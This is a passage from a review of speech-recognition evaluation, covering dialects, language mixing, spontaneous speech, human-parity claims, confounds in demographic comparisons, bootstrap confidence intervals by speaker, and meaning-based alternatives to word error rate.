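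The same benchmark includes older Mandarin speakers, which allows a rough comparison. Whisper's CER for them was 21.2% and Qwen3-ASR 1.7B's was 10.4%. Qwen's CER was lower for Cantonese, at 7.1%, but higher for Wu (24.2%) and Gan (49.5%). A good result for "Chinese" is therefore weak evidence of accuracy on Wu or Gan, and error rates need not be higher than for Mandarin when a variety has enough training data.

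The Chinese figures are less reliable than the Arabic ones. Several of the varieties have no agreed writing system, so the transcribers often chose characters by their sound, and a system that chose different characters for the same sound would be marked wrong. For Min, the references are Mandarin translations of what the speakers said, so a system that translated into Mandarin would score better than one that transcribed the Min accurately. The Cantonese and Wu recordings also come from collections that other researchers had already published, so some models may have trained on similar material.

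### Speech that mixes languages

FLEURS probably understates a system's error rate on everyday speech in any language that people routinely mix with another. Its speakers read translated sentences aloud, so a Hindi or Filipino speaker reads whole sentences in one language. In conversation, the same person may use an English word for a product, a job or a feeling, or switch to English for half a sentence.

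When speakers mix English words into Hindi or Filipino, a transcription system has to recognise those words in a Hindi or Filipino pronunciation and decide which script to write them in. Many systems have a language setting, and one set to Hindi may turn an English word into the nearest Hindi one. Even a correctly recognised word can count as an error, because English words have no fixed spelling in Hindi's Devanagari script. Bhogale and colleagues accept alternative spellings largely for this reason.

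The YouTube results are consistent with this explanation. Scribe v2's WER rose from FLEURS to YouTube by about 8 points for Vietnamese and Thai, 20 for Indonesian and Filipino, and 35 for Malay. Filipinos and Malaysians mix a lot of English into their speech. But Malay also has strong regional dialects, and background noise may differ between the two sets, so mixing may not be the main cause. Tu and colleagues recorded pure Tagalog, the basis of Filipino, separately from Tagalog mixed with English, but they give a single Filipino figure in their main results. They also discarded segments that were mainly in another language, so their test may understate how much people mix languages.

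In Voice of India, error rates were slightly higher for higher-income speakers than for others. Bhogale and colleagues suggest this may be because higher-income speakers mix in more English. They also found that systems with good FLEURS scores often did much worse on Voice of India's phone calls, particularly in languages that build long words. They suspect that developers have tuned models to FLEURS because it is public and never changes.

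Gatere provides the most direct measurement, which suggests that language mixing accounts for little of the error. In its Kalenjin test, removing the 68 of 2,557 utterances that annotators had marked as containing a switch to another language lowered the WER only from 73.2% to 73.0%. The annotators may have missed many switches, and the Kenyan recordings do contain garbled borrowings, such as "huduma synda" for "Huduma Center", a Kenyan government service centre. Even so, most of the errors in the Kalenjin test were in Kalenjin.

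## Read speech against spontaneous speech

Part of the increase in error rates from FLEURS to YouTube probably comes from speaking style, because FLEURS speakers read sentences aloud, while most people in the videos spoke spontaneously.

### What changes when people talk

People reading aloud have the words in front of them, but people speaking spontaneously plan their wording as they go. They say "um" and "uh", repeat words, and abandon sentences to begin again. Linguists call these interruptions disfluencies. *Investigating the effect of spontaneous speech features on by-speaker automatic speech recognition* (Wormald and Harrington, 2026) gives the example "he was- he wore a bla- dark grey coat".

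People tend to speak faster spontaneously than when they read aloud, and they shorten or drop sounds, so that "probably" comes out as "probly". This gives a recogniser less sound to work with. Words broken off halfway also make the next word harder to predict from context. In a conversation, two people may talk at the same time.

Wormald and Harrington studied the 13 young men from Bradford and Leicester whose conversations Harrington and colleagues had used, taking five minutes from each. CrisperWhisper's average WER was 9.88%, but individual rates ran from 3.06% to 32.39%. Ten men had rates below the average, and the other three, all above 14%, raised it.

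No single habit explained the errors. CrisperWhisper correctly transcribed 93% of the "um"s and "uh"s, 73% to 78% of repeated or abandoned phrases, and only 30% to 56% of repeated or broken-off words. The man with the most disfluencies, 111 in five minutes, had an unremarkable error rate because most of his were "um" and "uh". Speaking speed was also a poor guide to error rate. The speaker with the lowest error rate averaged 5.7 syllables a second, and the speaker with the highest averaged 6.0. The first articulated very precisely, while the second slurred his consonants and often broke off mid-word.

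Thirteen speakers are too few to show how common that combination is. The recording conditions also favoured the system, because each man wore a microphone in a quiet room and the researchers cut out the other person's voice. Overlapping talk would presumably have raised the error rates.

### Hesitations and repairs in the score

Both transcribers and systems can write down a false start or leave it out. If someone says "he was he wore a um grey coat", the Open ASR Leaderboard's rules remove "um" before scoring but keep "he was". The table gives the WER for two outputs that a reader would call correct.

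| | Reference keeps "he was" | Reference omits "he was" |
|---|---|---|
| Output keeps "he was" | 0% | 40% |
| Output omits "he was" | 29% | 0% |

Srivastav and colleagues list disfluencies in the reference transcripts of two of the leaderboard's test sets, the AMI meetings and the Earnings22 calls, but not in those of SPGISpeech, which also contains spontaneous speech. Transcribing every repetition therefore probably lowers a system's word error rate on some sets and raises it on others.

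Mansoor and colleagues ran Google's Gemini on their dictated messages with and without a setting that cleans up disfluencies. The setting cut the WER from 6.9% to 3.9% when they scored the transcripts against the script. When they scored them against what the reader had said, slips included, the WER rose from 3.7% to 4.6%, though this rise could be due to chance. The setting helps someone sending a message, but may be worse for a court or a linguist that needs the exact words.

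Disfluencies may also have affected the ranking in *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (McGuire, 2025), which tested five systems on 24 second-language speakers. All 24 read sentences aloud, and 22 also told a story from pictures. Rev AI had the highest match error rate of the five on the sentences (8.6%, against 5.4% for Whisper) and the lowest on the stories (6.3%). The reference transcripts kept the hesitations, so Rev AI may have done better on the stories partly because it wrote the hesitations down.

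### The claim of human parity

Developers first claimed to match human transcribers on read speech. As McGuire recounts, the 2015 paper on the Deep Speech 2 system reported a WER of 5.33% on LibriSpeech, compared with 5.83% for people hired online to transcribe the same recordings. The comparison is fairly clean because both sets of transcripts can be checked against the text of the book being read.

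A conversation has no script to check a transcript against, but in 2016 Xiong and colleagues at Microsoft claimed that their system matched professional transcribers on telephone calls (the paper was published in 2017). They tested it on calls from Switchboard, in which strangers discussed set topics, and CallHome, in which people rang family and friends. The transcribers, one writing and another checking, had a WER of 5.9% on the Switchboard calls and 11.3% on the CallHome calls. Microsoft's system had 5.8% and 11.0%.

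Human transcribers also wrote the reference transcripts. The "human error rate" therefore includes disagreements between two groups of people about unclear words and about what to write down, and a system that has learned the reference's conventions has an advantage over professionals who follow their own. Parity also occurred at a different error rate on each part of the test. On the calls between family and friends, both the people and the system differed from the reference on about one word in nine.

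Szymański and colleagues replied in 2020 with *WER we are and WER we think we are*. They ran three commercial systems on a private collection of real conversations and on a public telephone benchmark, and found error rates far above the best published ones. The results undermined the idea that parity on Switchboard meant parity in conversation generally. They did not show that Microsoft's figures were wrong, because Microsoft had tested a research system built for telephone speech on a well-known set of calls, whereas a commercial service has to handle whatever its customers record.

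### Conversation in 2026

*RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (Ayllon, Baird and colleagues, 2026), released by Hume AI in July 2026, is the broadest recent comparison of speaking conditions in English. It tested 40 speech recognition systems on four private sets of recordings. The largest has 15.4 hours of conversation between pairs of people. The other three, of about an hour or less each, come from online videos and cover accents, emotional speech, and speech over music or noise. The benchmark uses the Open ASR Leaderboard's scoring rules. The table shows the range of WERs reported for the ten leading systems.

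| Recordings | WER of the ten leading systems |
|---|---|
| Conversation | 6.5% to 8.8% |
| Native English accents | 4.4% to 7.0% |
| Second-language English | 6.6% to 13.0% |
| Speech over music | 2.6% to 4.0% |
| Speech over noise | 12.5% to 19.5% |

ElevenLabs Scribe had the lowest error rate on three of the four sets. On the fourth, conversation, it came third at 7.32%, behind Qwen3-ASR 1.7B (6.45%) and Google's Chirp 3 (7.05%). The Qwen model also led on AppTek's call-centre conversations.

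Ayllon and colleagues suggest that systems with a built-in language model cope better with hesitations and corrections. That is plausible, but their benchmark has no read speech to compare with, and less than a point separates first place from third. They also write that clean benchmarks predict performance least accurately on conversation, because error rates across all systems reach 31.5%. The weakest systems account for that range. The ten leading systems differ less on conversation than on second-language English or noise.

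A good system now gets about one word in 15 wrong when two people chat. This is no lower than Microsoft's 5.8% on Switchboard, but the two figures come from unrelated recordings. Ayllon and colleagues do not give a human error rate for theirs, so the claim of parity with human transcribers remains untested on this material.

Speakers of second-language English, from countries such as India, Nigeria and the Philippines where many people use it alongside another language, had error rates 1.5 to 2 times those of native speakers. Across all non-native speakers, the gap ranged from 2.2 percentage points for Scribe to 8.0 for AssemblyAI's Universal-3 Pro. Comparing standard American speech with all other accents hid much of this gap, because the second group included native speakers whose speech the systems recognised easily. The leaderboard's US and non-US averages have the same weakness.

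These accent results come from only ten clips for each of the 23 accents, or under three minutes of speech per accent. Human raters checked accent labels generated by Google's Gemini. They also made the reference transcripts by correcting a machine-generated draft, which may have favoured whichever system produced it. Hume AI also has a commercial interest, since it sells evaluations of voice systems and advertises them in *Introducing Real World VoiceEQ* (2026), its announcement on Hugging Face's site.

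All ten leading systems transcribed cheerful speech less accurately than angry speech. Scribe's WER was 7.8% on excited, amused or laughing speakers and 4.2% on agitated, negative ones. People rarely laugh while reading a prompt, so a test of read sentences would not show this difference.

The difference between music and noise is much larger. The median WER across all systems was 4.8% over music and 20.5% over noise, and CrisperWhisper's rose from 7.3% to 57.2%. Ayllon and colleagues attribute this to babble, the sound of other people talking, because recognisers have no simple way to separate the target voice from the others. Their noise set also includes traffic, so it does not show the effect of babble alone. Mansoor and colleagues tested babble separately, using audiobook sentences that other researchers had replayed in a room while several people talked. WERs ranged from 38.7% to 94.9%,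 mostly because of missing words. Gemini's was high partly because it returned nothing for 67 of the 100 clips. Read speech in a noisy room can therefore be far harder to transcribe than conversation in a quiet room.

### Short and long recordings

The Open ASR Leaderboard has separate English rankings for clips of up to 30 seconds and for longer recordings. In March 2026 Cohere Transcribe led the short-form ranking with an average WER of 5.42%, but averaged 9.73% on the long recordings. The table compares some of the averages that Srivastav and colleagues report.

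| System | Short-form WER | Long-form WER | Increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs Scribe v2 | 5.83% | 7.32% | 1.5 |
| Speechmatics Enhanced | 6.91% | 8.80% | 1.9 |
| AssemblyAI Universal 3 Pro | 6.21% | 8.34% | 2.1 |
| Whisper Large v3 | 7.44% | 11.2% | 3.8 |
| Cohere Transcribe | 5.42% | 9.73% | 4.3 |
| Parakeet v3 | 6.32% | 10.7% | 4.4 |
| Canary-Qwen | 5.63% | 11.2% | 5.6 |

At least three things change between the rankings, so the increase may not come from conversational speech alone. One is the length of the recordings. Many models need long recordings cut into pieces, and words near the cuts can go missing or appear twice.

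The long-form ranking also differs in speaking style. It consists of TED talks, two sets of company earnings calls and the CORAAL interviews, with no audiobooks or parliamentary speeches.

The speakers also differ, because the CORAAL interviews are with African Americans. The four long-form sets count equally, so one hard set can raise the average WER a lot. If Cohere's model had matched its short-form average on the other three, a WER of 22.7% on CORAAL would account for the whole increase from short-form to long-form. Its actual WER on CORAAL is probably lower, because earnings calls are harder than audiobooks and would have raised the average even without CORAAL.

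Harder recordings should raise every system's WER, but Canary-Qwen's rose nearly four times as much as Scribe's, so part of the increase seems to depend on how each system handles long audio. Canary-Qwen also failed almost completely on the long African conversations in *AfriSpeech-MultiBench*. Srivastav and colleagues say the exact reasons are unknown, and mention how the audio is cut, how much a model can take in at once and the greater number of disfluencies in long recordings. The three hours of TED talks appear in both rankings, so comparing a system's two results on them comes closest to isolating the effect of length.

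### Whether talking widens the accent gap

If an accent raises the error rate and talking raises it too, a speaker with an accent who is talking gets both. The two effects might simply add up, or each might make the other worse. If they only add up,

WER (accented, talking) = WER (accented, reading) + WER (standard, talking) − WER (standard, reading).

A higher rate than this would mean that spontaneous speech widens the accent gap. Testing that requires recordings of the same people reading aloud and speaking spontaneously. The Dutch collection JASMIN has them, since its speakers typically both read aloud and talked to a machine (Zhang, De Valck and Scharenborg, 2026, *Speech recognition performance disparities between Dutch diverse speaker groups*).

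*Quantifying Bias in Automatic Speech Recognition* (2021) analysed read and spontaneous speech separately, on the reasoning that less prepared speech leaves more room for personal pronunciation and word choice, which might change the gap. The table uses later results from *How to Evaluate Automatic Speech Recognition*, which cover 63 native and 53 non-native speakers from the same collection, mostly teenagers. The Conformer models are recognisers that the researchers trained from scratch on speech from Dutch adults. The last column is the sum from the formula.

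| Model | Native, reading | Native, talking | Non-native, reading | Non-native, talking | Non-native, talking, if effects add up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper small | 25.5% | 40.6% | 53.8% | 59.3% | 68.9% |
| Whisper small, fine-tuned on Dutch | 22.4% | 37.6% | 57.7% | 59.6% | 72.9% |
| Conformer | 21.5% | 38.6% | 52.2% | 58.2% | 69.3% |
| Conformer, altered copies of training speech added | 18.4% | 26.4% | 49.6% | 50.5% | 57.6% |

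Error rates were higher for spontaneous speech than for read speech among both native and non-native speakers, but the increase was much smaller for non-native speakers. With Whisper small, the gap between the groups was 28.3 percentage points for read speech and 18.7 for spontaneous speech. The gap narrowed in all four models, and also between non-native adults and native speakers over 65. The combined effect of being a non-native speaker and speaking spontaneously was therefore smaller than the sum of the two separate effects.

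One reason may be that the non-native speakers' error rates were already between about 50% and 58% when they read, which leaves less room for them to rise. Another may be that reading aloud is hard in a new language. Zhang and colleagues report that most of the non-native adults in JASMIN were at beginner or elementary level. Speakers at that level can stumble over written words they would never choose in conversation.

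These were small research models, and people speak more carefully to a machine than to a friend. But *You don't understand me!* (2024) found a similar result in Swedish recordings, where native speakers' advantage was less obvious in spontaneous speech than in read sentences.

The English evidence weakly suggests the opposite. Metzger and colleagues found a gap twice as large on unscripted speech as on read sentences, but it depended on a single American recording and did not affect the same accent in both styles. In McGuire's study of the same collection, Rev AI's error rate on second-language speakers was lower when they told a story than when they read.

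Regional dialects may behave differently from second-language accents, because sentences written to be read aloud leave out dialect grammar. One of the Bradford men in Wormald and Harrington's study tended to drop "the", as in "sit in park", and the researchers attribute his WER of over 14% largely to his regional accent. If he had been reading aloud, the script would have included "the".

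## What a fair comparison between groups must control

Besides accent and dialect, groups may differ in speaking style, microphones, topics and how well the transcribers understood them. Any of these other differences can raise a group's error rate. A gap in error rates shows that a system serves one group worse only if they are too small to explain it.

### Microphones, rooms and noise

Room echo alone can raise the error rate as much as some accents do. In *RIR-Mega-Speech* (2026), Whisper's small version had a WER of 5.2% on 1,500 clean recordings and 7.7% on copies of them with echo. The increase is close to the gap between Canadian and General US speakers in AppTek's call-centre recordings, although the voices and words in the echo test were identical.

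Some groups also tend to have worse recordings than others. Aksënova, Chen and colleagues point out that recording quality can vary by region, and that regions differ in who lives there. Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026) write in *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* that background noise tends to be louder for people of lower socioeconomic status.

Herron and colleagues recommend checking noise levels before comparing groups. In their own tests, they dropped every recording with a signal-to-noise ratio below 10 decibels, meaning that the speech was less than ten times as powerful as the background. This helps show whether a system has trouble with the voices themselves, but people in noisy homes use speech recognition too, and noise may harm some groups more than others. In tests by Ginjala and colleagues, noise at that same ratio raised one model's WER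 for Indian speakers but not for Canadians. *Speech Robust Bench* (2024), which covers 114 kinds of difficult recording, reports noticeable differences between men and women, and between English and Spanish speakers, in how well models coped. Testers who drop noisy recordings should therefore also publish results that include them.

### Words, transcripts and labels

If one group talks about medicine and another about the weather, a speech recogniser will probably make more errors on the first group, whatever its accent. To check for this, Herron and colleagues counted the share of each speaker's words that were missing from a standard English dictionary. The share varied little between groups in their data, and the worst-served groups did not always have the most unusual vocabulary. The check is crude, because every word of a dialect sentence such as "he a pastor" is in the dictionary. Having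 every group say the same words is not always fairer, because it leaves out a group's own grammar and vocabulary.

Reference transcripts can raise one group's error rate more than another's. Dutch speakers often shorten "het" (it) to "'t" and "mijn" (my) to "m'n". Popa reports in *How good are humans at recognizing Flemish speech* that both people and ASR systems struggled with these pairs. A group that shortens more words can therefore get extra errors that hardly matter to a reader.

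The choice of what to transcribe can also change which system looks best. Mei and colleagues tested six commercial services on interviews with people who have aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage. Whisper was significantly better than Amazon's service when the transcripts kept hesitations, broken-off words and repetitions, and significantly worse when the researchers removed them. All six people with aphasia who were asked which version they preferred chose the cleanest one as closest to what they had meant. Six is very few, though most tests involve even less consultation.

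Speakers usually label their own accent and ethnicity, and they may not use the labels in the same way. Suppose a system has a WER of 14% for people with strong Scottish accents and 7% for people with standard accents. If a fifth of those who call their accent Scottish speak close to the standard, the measured WER for the "Scottish" group is 12.6%. Broad categories also hide differences within a group. Herron and colleagues mention a collection whose "Asian" dialect group combines speakers from South and East Asia.

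### Men and women in Fair-Speech

Even with good labels, groups can differ in more than the trait under study. Herron and colleagues show this with Fair-Speech, a dataset that Veliche, Huang and colleagues published for Meta in *Towards measuring fairness in speech recognition* (2024). It has about 26,500 voice commands from 593 people in the United States, who were paid to record themselves and reported their own age, gender, ethnicity and first language. Herron and colleagues describe the commands as unscripted. If so, speakers chose their own words, and differences in wording may account for some of the gaps that other researchers have found between groups in this dataset.

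They tested one version of Whisper and two of Wav2Vec2, averaging the WER of each speaker's recordings and then averaging over speakers. For each group they calculated

relative error = 100 × (group's WER − WER of all speakers) / WER of all speakers.

A group with a word error rate of 12% on a test that averages 10% has a relative error of +20%. The study then used a t-test to check whether each group's relative error differed from zero by more than chance would easily explain. One weakness is that a group that makes up most of the test will always have a relative error close to zero, because it largely determines the average.

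The first results looked odd. Men's WER was about twice women's, a much larger difference than in similar studies. WER was higher for people aged 31 to 45 than for any other age group, although voices change little in middle age. Most of the differences between first languages were not significant, because few languages had enough speakers. WER was slightly above average for native English speakers and lower for several groups of non-native speakers.

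The men in Fair-Speech are far more likely than the women to be African American, and that alone could produce a gap in WER between them. Suppose a system's WER is 20% for Black speakers and 10% for everyone else, whatever their gender. If 70% of the men and 20% of the women are Black, the men's WER is 17% and the women's is 12%. A difference in racial makeup can't make the ratio between men and women larger than the ratio between Black speakers and everyone else, so it may not fully explain the twofold gap between men and women.

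To separate the traits, Herron and colleagues compared only groups that matched on every recorded trait except one, such as men and women of the same age, ethnicity, first language and social background. The overall differences by age and gender disappeared. Only ethnicity still made a significant difference, with more errors than average for Black speakers and fewer for white speakers. Black native speakers of English had the highest error rates in all three models, which raised the average for native speakers as a whole and explained the first-language puzzle.

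Matching on five traits leaves so few people in each group that a test can easily miss a real difference, so Herron and colleagues go too far in concluding that gender, age and social background have no broad effect on accuracy. Men had many more errors than women in some matched groups and many fewer in others. The finding for Black speakers is more convincing because it appeared in all three models and remained after matching.

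The result for white speakers is less secure. Herron and colleagues found that they were recognised best among native speakers of English. But when Ginjala and colleagues tested the same medium-sized Whisper on the same collection, WER was 9.9% for white speakers, 6.2% for Hispanic speakers and 3.8% for Asian speakers. The results may differ because Herron and colleagues compared only native speakers and removed speakers and recordings whose error rates were more than three standard deviations from the mean. A few very bad transcripts could have raised the rate for white speakers in Ginjala and colleagues' study.

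Removing extreme cases keeps one unusual voice from determining a small group's result, but it can also hide the system's own failures. For example, Whisper's loops of repeated phrases would show up as extreme cases, and they accounted for a large part of its errors on Indian speakers.

### How many people a comparison needs

Individuals with the same accent can differ widely, so a group's error rate depends on who happened to take part. With σ for the standard deviation of individual speakers' error rates and δ for the gap between two groups, the number of speakers needed in each group is

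n > 2 × (z_α + z_β)² × σ² / δ²,

where z_α and z_β are constants that depend on how much risk of a false alarm or a missed gap the tester accepts. For a gap of 10 points, a standard deviation of 15 points and the usual levels of risk, Herron and colleagues arrive at about 35 speakers per group. That is the figure for a test that allows a gap in either direction. The one-directional test they describe would need about 28. A gap of 5 points would take four times as many people. Recording each person for longer helps only a little, because it does nothing about the differences between people.

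If the error rates of AppTek's speakers had a standard deviation of 5 points, 12 speakers per accent would be enough to detect a gap of about 6 points four times out of five. The error rates of the 13 men from Bradford and Leicester varied more than that. AppTek's gaps of seven points are therefore credible but not certain, even though its 12 models agree, because all 12 transcribed the same people.

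Many papers report a confidence interval, a range of plausible values for the true error rate, calculated by bootstrapping. A computer draws many random samples from the test recordings, allowing repeats, and calculates the WER of each. The interval is the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. Its width depends on whether the computer draws individual recordings or speakers.

Suppose a group has four speakers with 100 recordings each. Three have a word error rate of 10% on every recording and the fourth, Dana, has 50%, so the group's rate is 20%. If a bootstrap draws 400 recordings with replacement, about a quarter will nearly always be Dana's, and the interval runs from about 18% to 22%. If it draws four speakers with replacement and keeps all of each speaker's recordings, Dana may appear several times or not at all, so the interval is much wider.

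| Times Dana is drawn | Chance | Group's WER |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32% | 10% |
| 1 | 42% | 20% |
| 2 | 21% | 30% |
| 3 | 5% | 40% |
| 4 | 0.4% | 50% |

The interval now runs from 10% to 40%. This wider interval is more appropriate for a claim about everyone with the accent, because the test includes only four speakers. The narrow one would be right for estimating how well the system would recognise more recordings of those four people.

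*Statistical Testing on ASR Performance via Blockwise Bootstrap* (2019) proposed estimating confidence intervals by resampling whole blocks of related recordings, and *Modeling Dependent Structure for Utterances in ASR Evaluation* (2022) describes a way of estimating the blocks from the data. *Neyshekar* (2026), a collection of Persian read speech, reports wider intervals from resampling its 30 test speakers than from resampling single recordings. This method becomes unreliable with very few speakers. In *No Detectable Change in Side-Level WER from Prompt-Level Context* (2026), a study of oral-history interviews, resampling only eight interviewees made one interval narrower, and the paper warns against reading this as stronger evidence.

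Ginjala and colleagues calculated their intervals by drawing single recordings, not speakers. On Fair-Speech, where each person contributed about 45 recordings, the intervals for Black and white speakers did not overlap in eight of the nine models. Some would probably overlap if the draws were by speaker. For Whisper medium, the intervals were 11.8% to 12.9% and 8.6% to 11.1%, less than a point apart. Drawing single recordings tends to give narrower intervals, but on Common Voice they were still wide for small groups. On African accents, the larger Granite model's error rate was 16.1%, with an interval of 8.7% to 23.9%, and the smaller model's was 10.0%, with an interval of 5.3% to 16.2%, so the larger model may not be worse.

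Testing more groups makes a false alarm more likely. With 14 accents and a 5% chance of a false alarm for each, the chance of at least one is about 51% if the tests are independent. Mei and colleagues corrected for this. They also matched their speakers with and without aphasia on age, gender, ethnicity, education, noise and length of speech, and the gap of 6 to 12 points remained. Their noise measure was the overall energy of the audio, which also rises when someone talks loudly, so the match on noise is only approximate.

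### What people can understand

Another way to judge a gap is to test people on the same recordings. If listeners also make more errors on one group, part of the difficulty may lie in the speech or the recording. *Benchmarking Human and Automatic Speech Recognition of Diverse Speech* (Huisman, Popa and colleagues, 2026) compared ASR systems with native Dutch listeners on speech from children, older adults and Flemish speakers. The systems did about as well as the listeners, and in some cases better.

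In *Comparing Human Listeners and Dutch ASR on Transcribing Child Speech* (Huisman, 2026), 20 people each transcribed 40 short utterances by children aged 7 to 11 who were talking to a machine. The listeners' WER was 17.6%, compared with 12.8% for Google's model and 18.5% for a research model. Neither model differed significantly from the listeners. Parents and carers did no better than other people (18.0% against 17.2%). The two sentences listeners found hardest, with WERs of 81% and 56%, came from the same nine-year-old, which again shows how much one child can affect the results in a set this small.

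Measured human performance also depends on the test conditions, such as how many times listeners may hear each clip. Huisman's listeners heard each clip once, as in a conversation. In an earlier trial, one person had a WER of 20.4% after one hearing and 13.7% when allowed three, though practice may explain some of the improvement. The reference transcripts, by contrast, came from trained transcribers whose work a second person checked.

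A comparison with human listeners also depends on who the listeners are. Popa found that ASR systems made fewer errors than Dutch listeners on Flemish speech, but Flemish listeners would presumably have done better. Weng's *Human vs AI* found that people and systems had similar error rates on Dutch speakers over 65 and tended to do badly on the same speakers. The listeners' accuracy differed significantly by the speaker's region and age, while the systems' did not.

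Studies of dysarthria, slurred speech caused by weak or poorly controlled muscles, show how much familiarity with a speaker can help a listener. *Personalized Automatic Speech Recognition for a Dysarthric and Tracheostomic Speaker* (2026) describes a Czech speaker whom eight strangers could not understand at all, with a character error rate (CER) of 118%. The speaker's four assistants averaged 71%, and the best of them, at 42%, did better than a model trained for this one person. In *Comparing Human and Automatic Recognition of Dutch Dysarthric Continuous Speech*, by Zhang, de Groot and colleagues (2026), both listeners and three standard systems had a WER above 70% for a Dutch speaker with severe dysarthria. Here, models did better than the listeners after training on the speaker's own recordings, though their WER was still above 23%.

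Showing that people find the same speech just as hard is therefore a weak excuse for a system's errors. It can show that a gap is not peculiar to machines, and if even a speaker's friends and family cannot make out the words, the recording may not contain enough information. But strangers' errors do not limit what a system could achieve, as the Dutch case shows. A listener who misses a word can also ask the speaker to repeat it, whereas someone reading an automatic transcript may not know that it contains an error. Whatever the cause of the errors, the speaker has to correct them.

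### Whether word error rate measures the harm

WER is a better guide to how much correcting a user must do than to how much meaning is lost. Cheng, Clemmensen and Das (2026), in *Beyond Word Error Rate: Auditing the Diversity Tax in Speech Recognition*, reviewed 305 speech recognition papers from three years of Interspeech, a leading speech conference. About 87% used WER, and 180 papers used no other metric. The "diversity tax" is the extra effort for people with less common ways of speaking, who have to keep adapting their pronunciation or correcting transcripts.

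One study compared WER with measures that take account of meaning. Embedding error rate (EmbER) penalises a wrong word less if it is close in meaning to the right one. Semantic distance (SemDist) compares the meaning of the whole output with that of the reference transcript. In a paragraph that many speakers read aloud, writing "this store" for "the store" and "plastic snack" for "plastic snake" each count as one word error. The penalty for the first is about a tenth of the penalty for the second under EmbER, and about a fifth under SemDist.

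The study ran four models, all several years old, on 185,000 recordings from five collections, including Fair-Speech, Common Voice and recordings of people with speech disorders. A regression then estimated how much each trait of a recording or speaker raised each measure while holding the others constant. From these estimates Cheng and colleagues built a sample difficulty index:

difficulty = sum of (weight × value) for noise, length and age + adjustments for sex, second-language status and speech disorder.

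Recordings with a higher index had higher average errors across the four models. The models' WER, CER and SemDist scores also differed more on these recordings. These results give the index only limited support, because the researchers estimated its weights from errors on the same recordings. Testing the index on new recordings would show whether it can predict which speakers a system will recognise poorly.

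The regression explained 4% of the variation in WER, 1% in CER and 29% in EmbER. Cheng and colleagues conclude that measures of meaning reveal biases that WER hides, but the figures support a weaker claim. The regression also included differences between models and between collections, so not all of the 29% comes from the speakers. Match error rate, which ignores meaning, behaved much like EmbER, and the researchers point to how such measures count invented and missing words. WER may look insensitive partly because a few transcripts with rates far above 100% outweigh the rest. SemDist, however, varied independently of the other measures, so it seems to add new information.

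Contrary to the idea of a tax, recordings by women and by second-language speakers were easier for the models to transcribe than others, though recordings by people with speech disorders were harder. The regression had no variable for ethnicity or accent, so some of these differences may come from the groups' different mixes of ethnicities and accents, which also made recognition look so much worse for men in Fair-Speech.

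Reporting a measure of meaning alongside WER would help show whether a group's extra errors are harmless spelling differences or lost content. This depends on the measure working in the language concerned, which Cheng and colleagues say still needs testing outside a few languages. Counting the names a system gets right would also help. *Beyond WER* (2026) notes that few studies of accented speech do this, although names and similar words carry much of the message.

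### What a benchmark should record about its speakers

These checks all require information about the speakers. Aksënova, van Esch and colleagues proposed in 2021 that a benchmark should record each speaker's regional variety, social dialect, first language, gender, age and any speech impairment. Where gender and age are missing, they suggest grouping voices by pitch as a rough substitute. They also advise starting from the people who will use the system. If those people have six accents and the test has labels for only four, the results won't show how well the system recognises the other two.

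Labels also make it possible to weight each group by its share of the users. In one example, non-native speakers supply 2% of the recordings but make up 15% of the users, so weighting would make the peculiarities of a few speakers count more than seven times as much. Combining labels, for example to study women in their twenties from Miami who speak Chicano English, soon leaves too few people in each group for a reliable comparison.

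Some newer collections provide much of what a fair comparison needs. *FairLENS* (2024), built for testing speech recognition in law enforcement, has more than 2,300 participants, who reported their own sex, age, race and accent. It aims to balance combinations of these traits as well as each trait alone. Tu and colleagues include separate sets of ten hours each for children and older adults, in both English and Chinese. LibriSpeech, by contrast, labels its readers' gender but not their accents.

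The 2021 list omits the recording conditions and an anonymous code showing which clips come from the same person, both of which are easy to record. *Neyshekar* includes such codes, but another Persian test set used in the same study does not, so the intervals for that set had to be calculated as if every recording came from a different speaker.

Some other labels are harder to collect. Fair-Speech includes no recordings of children, partly because such recordings raise privacy questions, and Herron and colleagues note that some countries forbid the analysis of ethnic minorities, citing a 1978 French law. Researchers can count dialect features in the speech itself, as linguists did for African American English. This needs no ethnic label and may come closer to what causes the errors.
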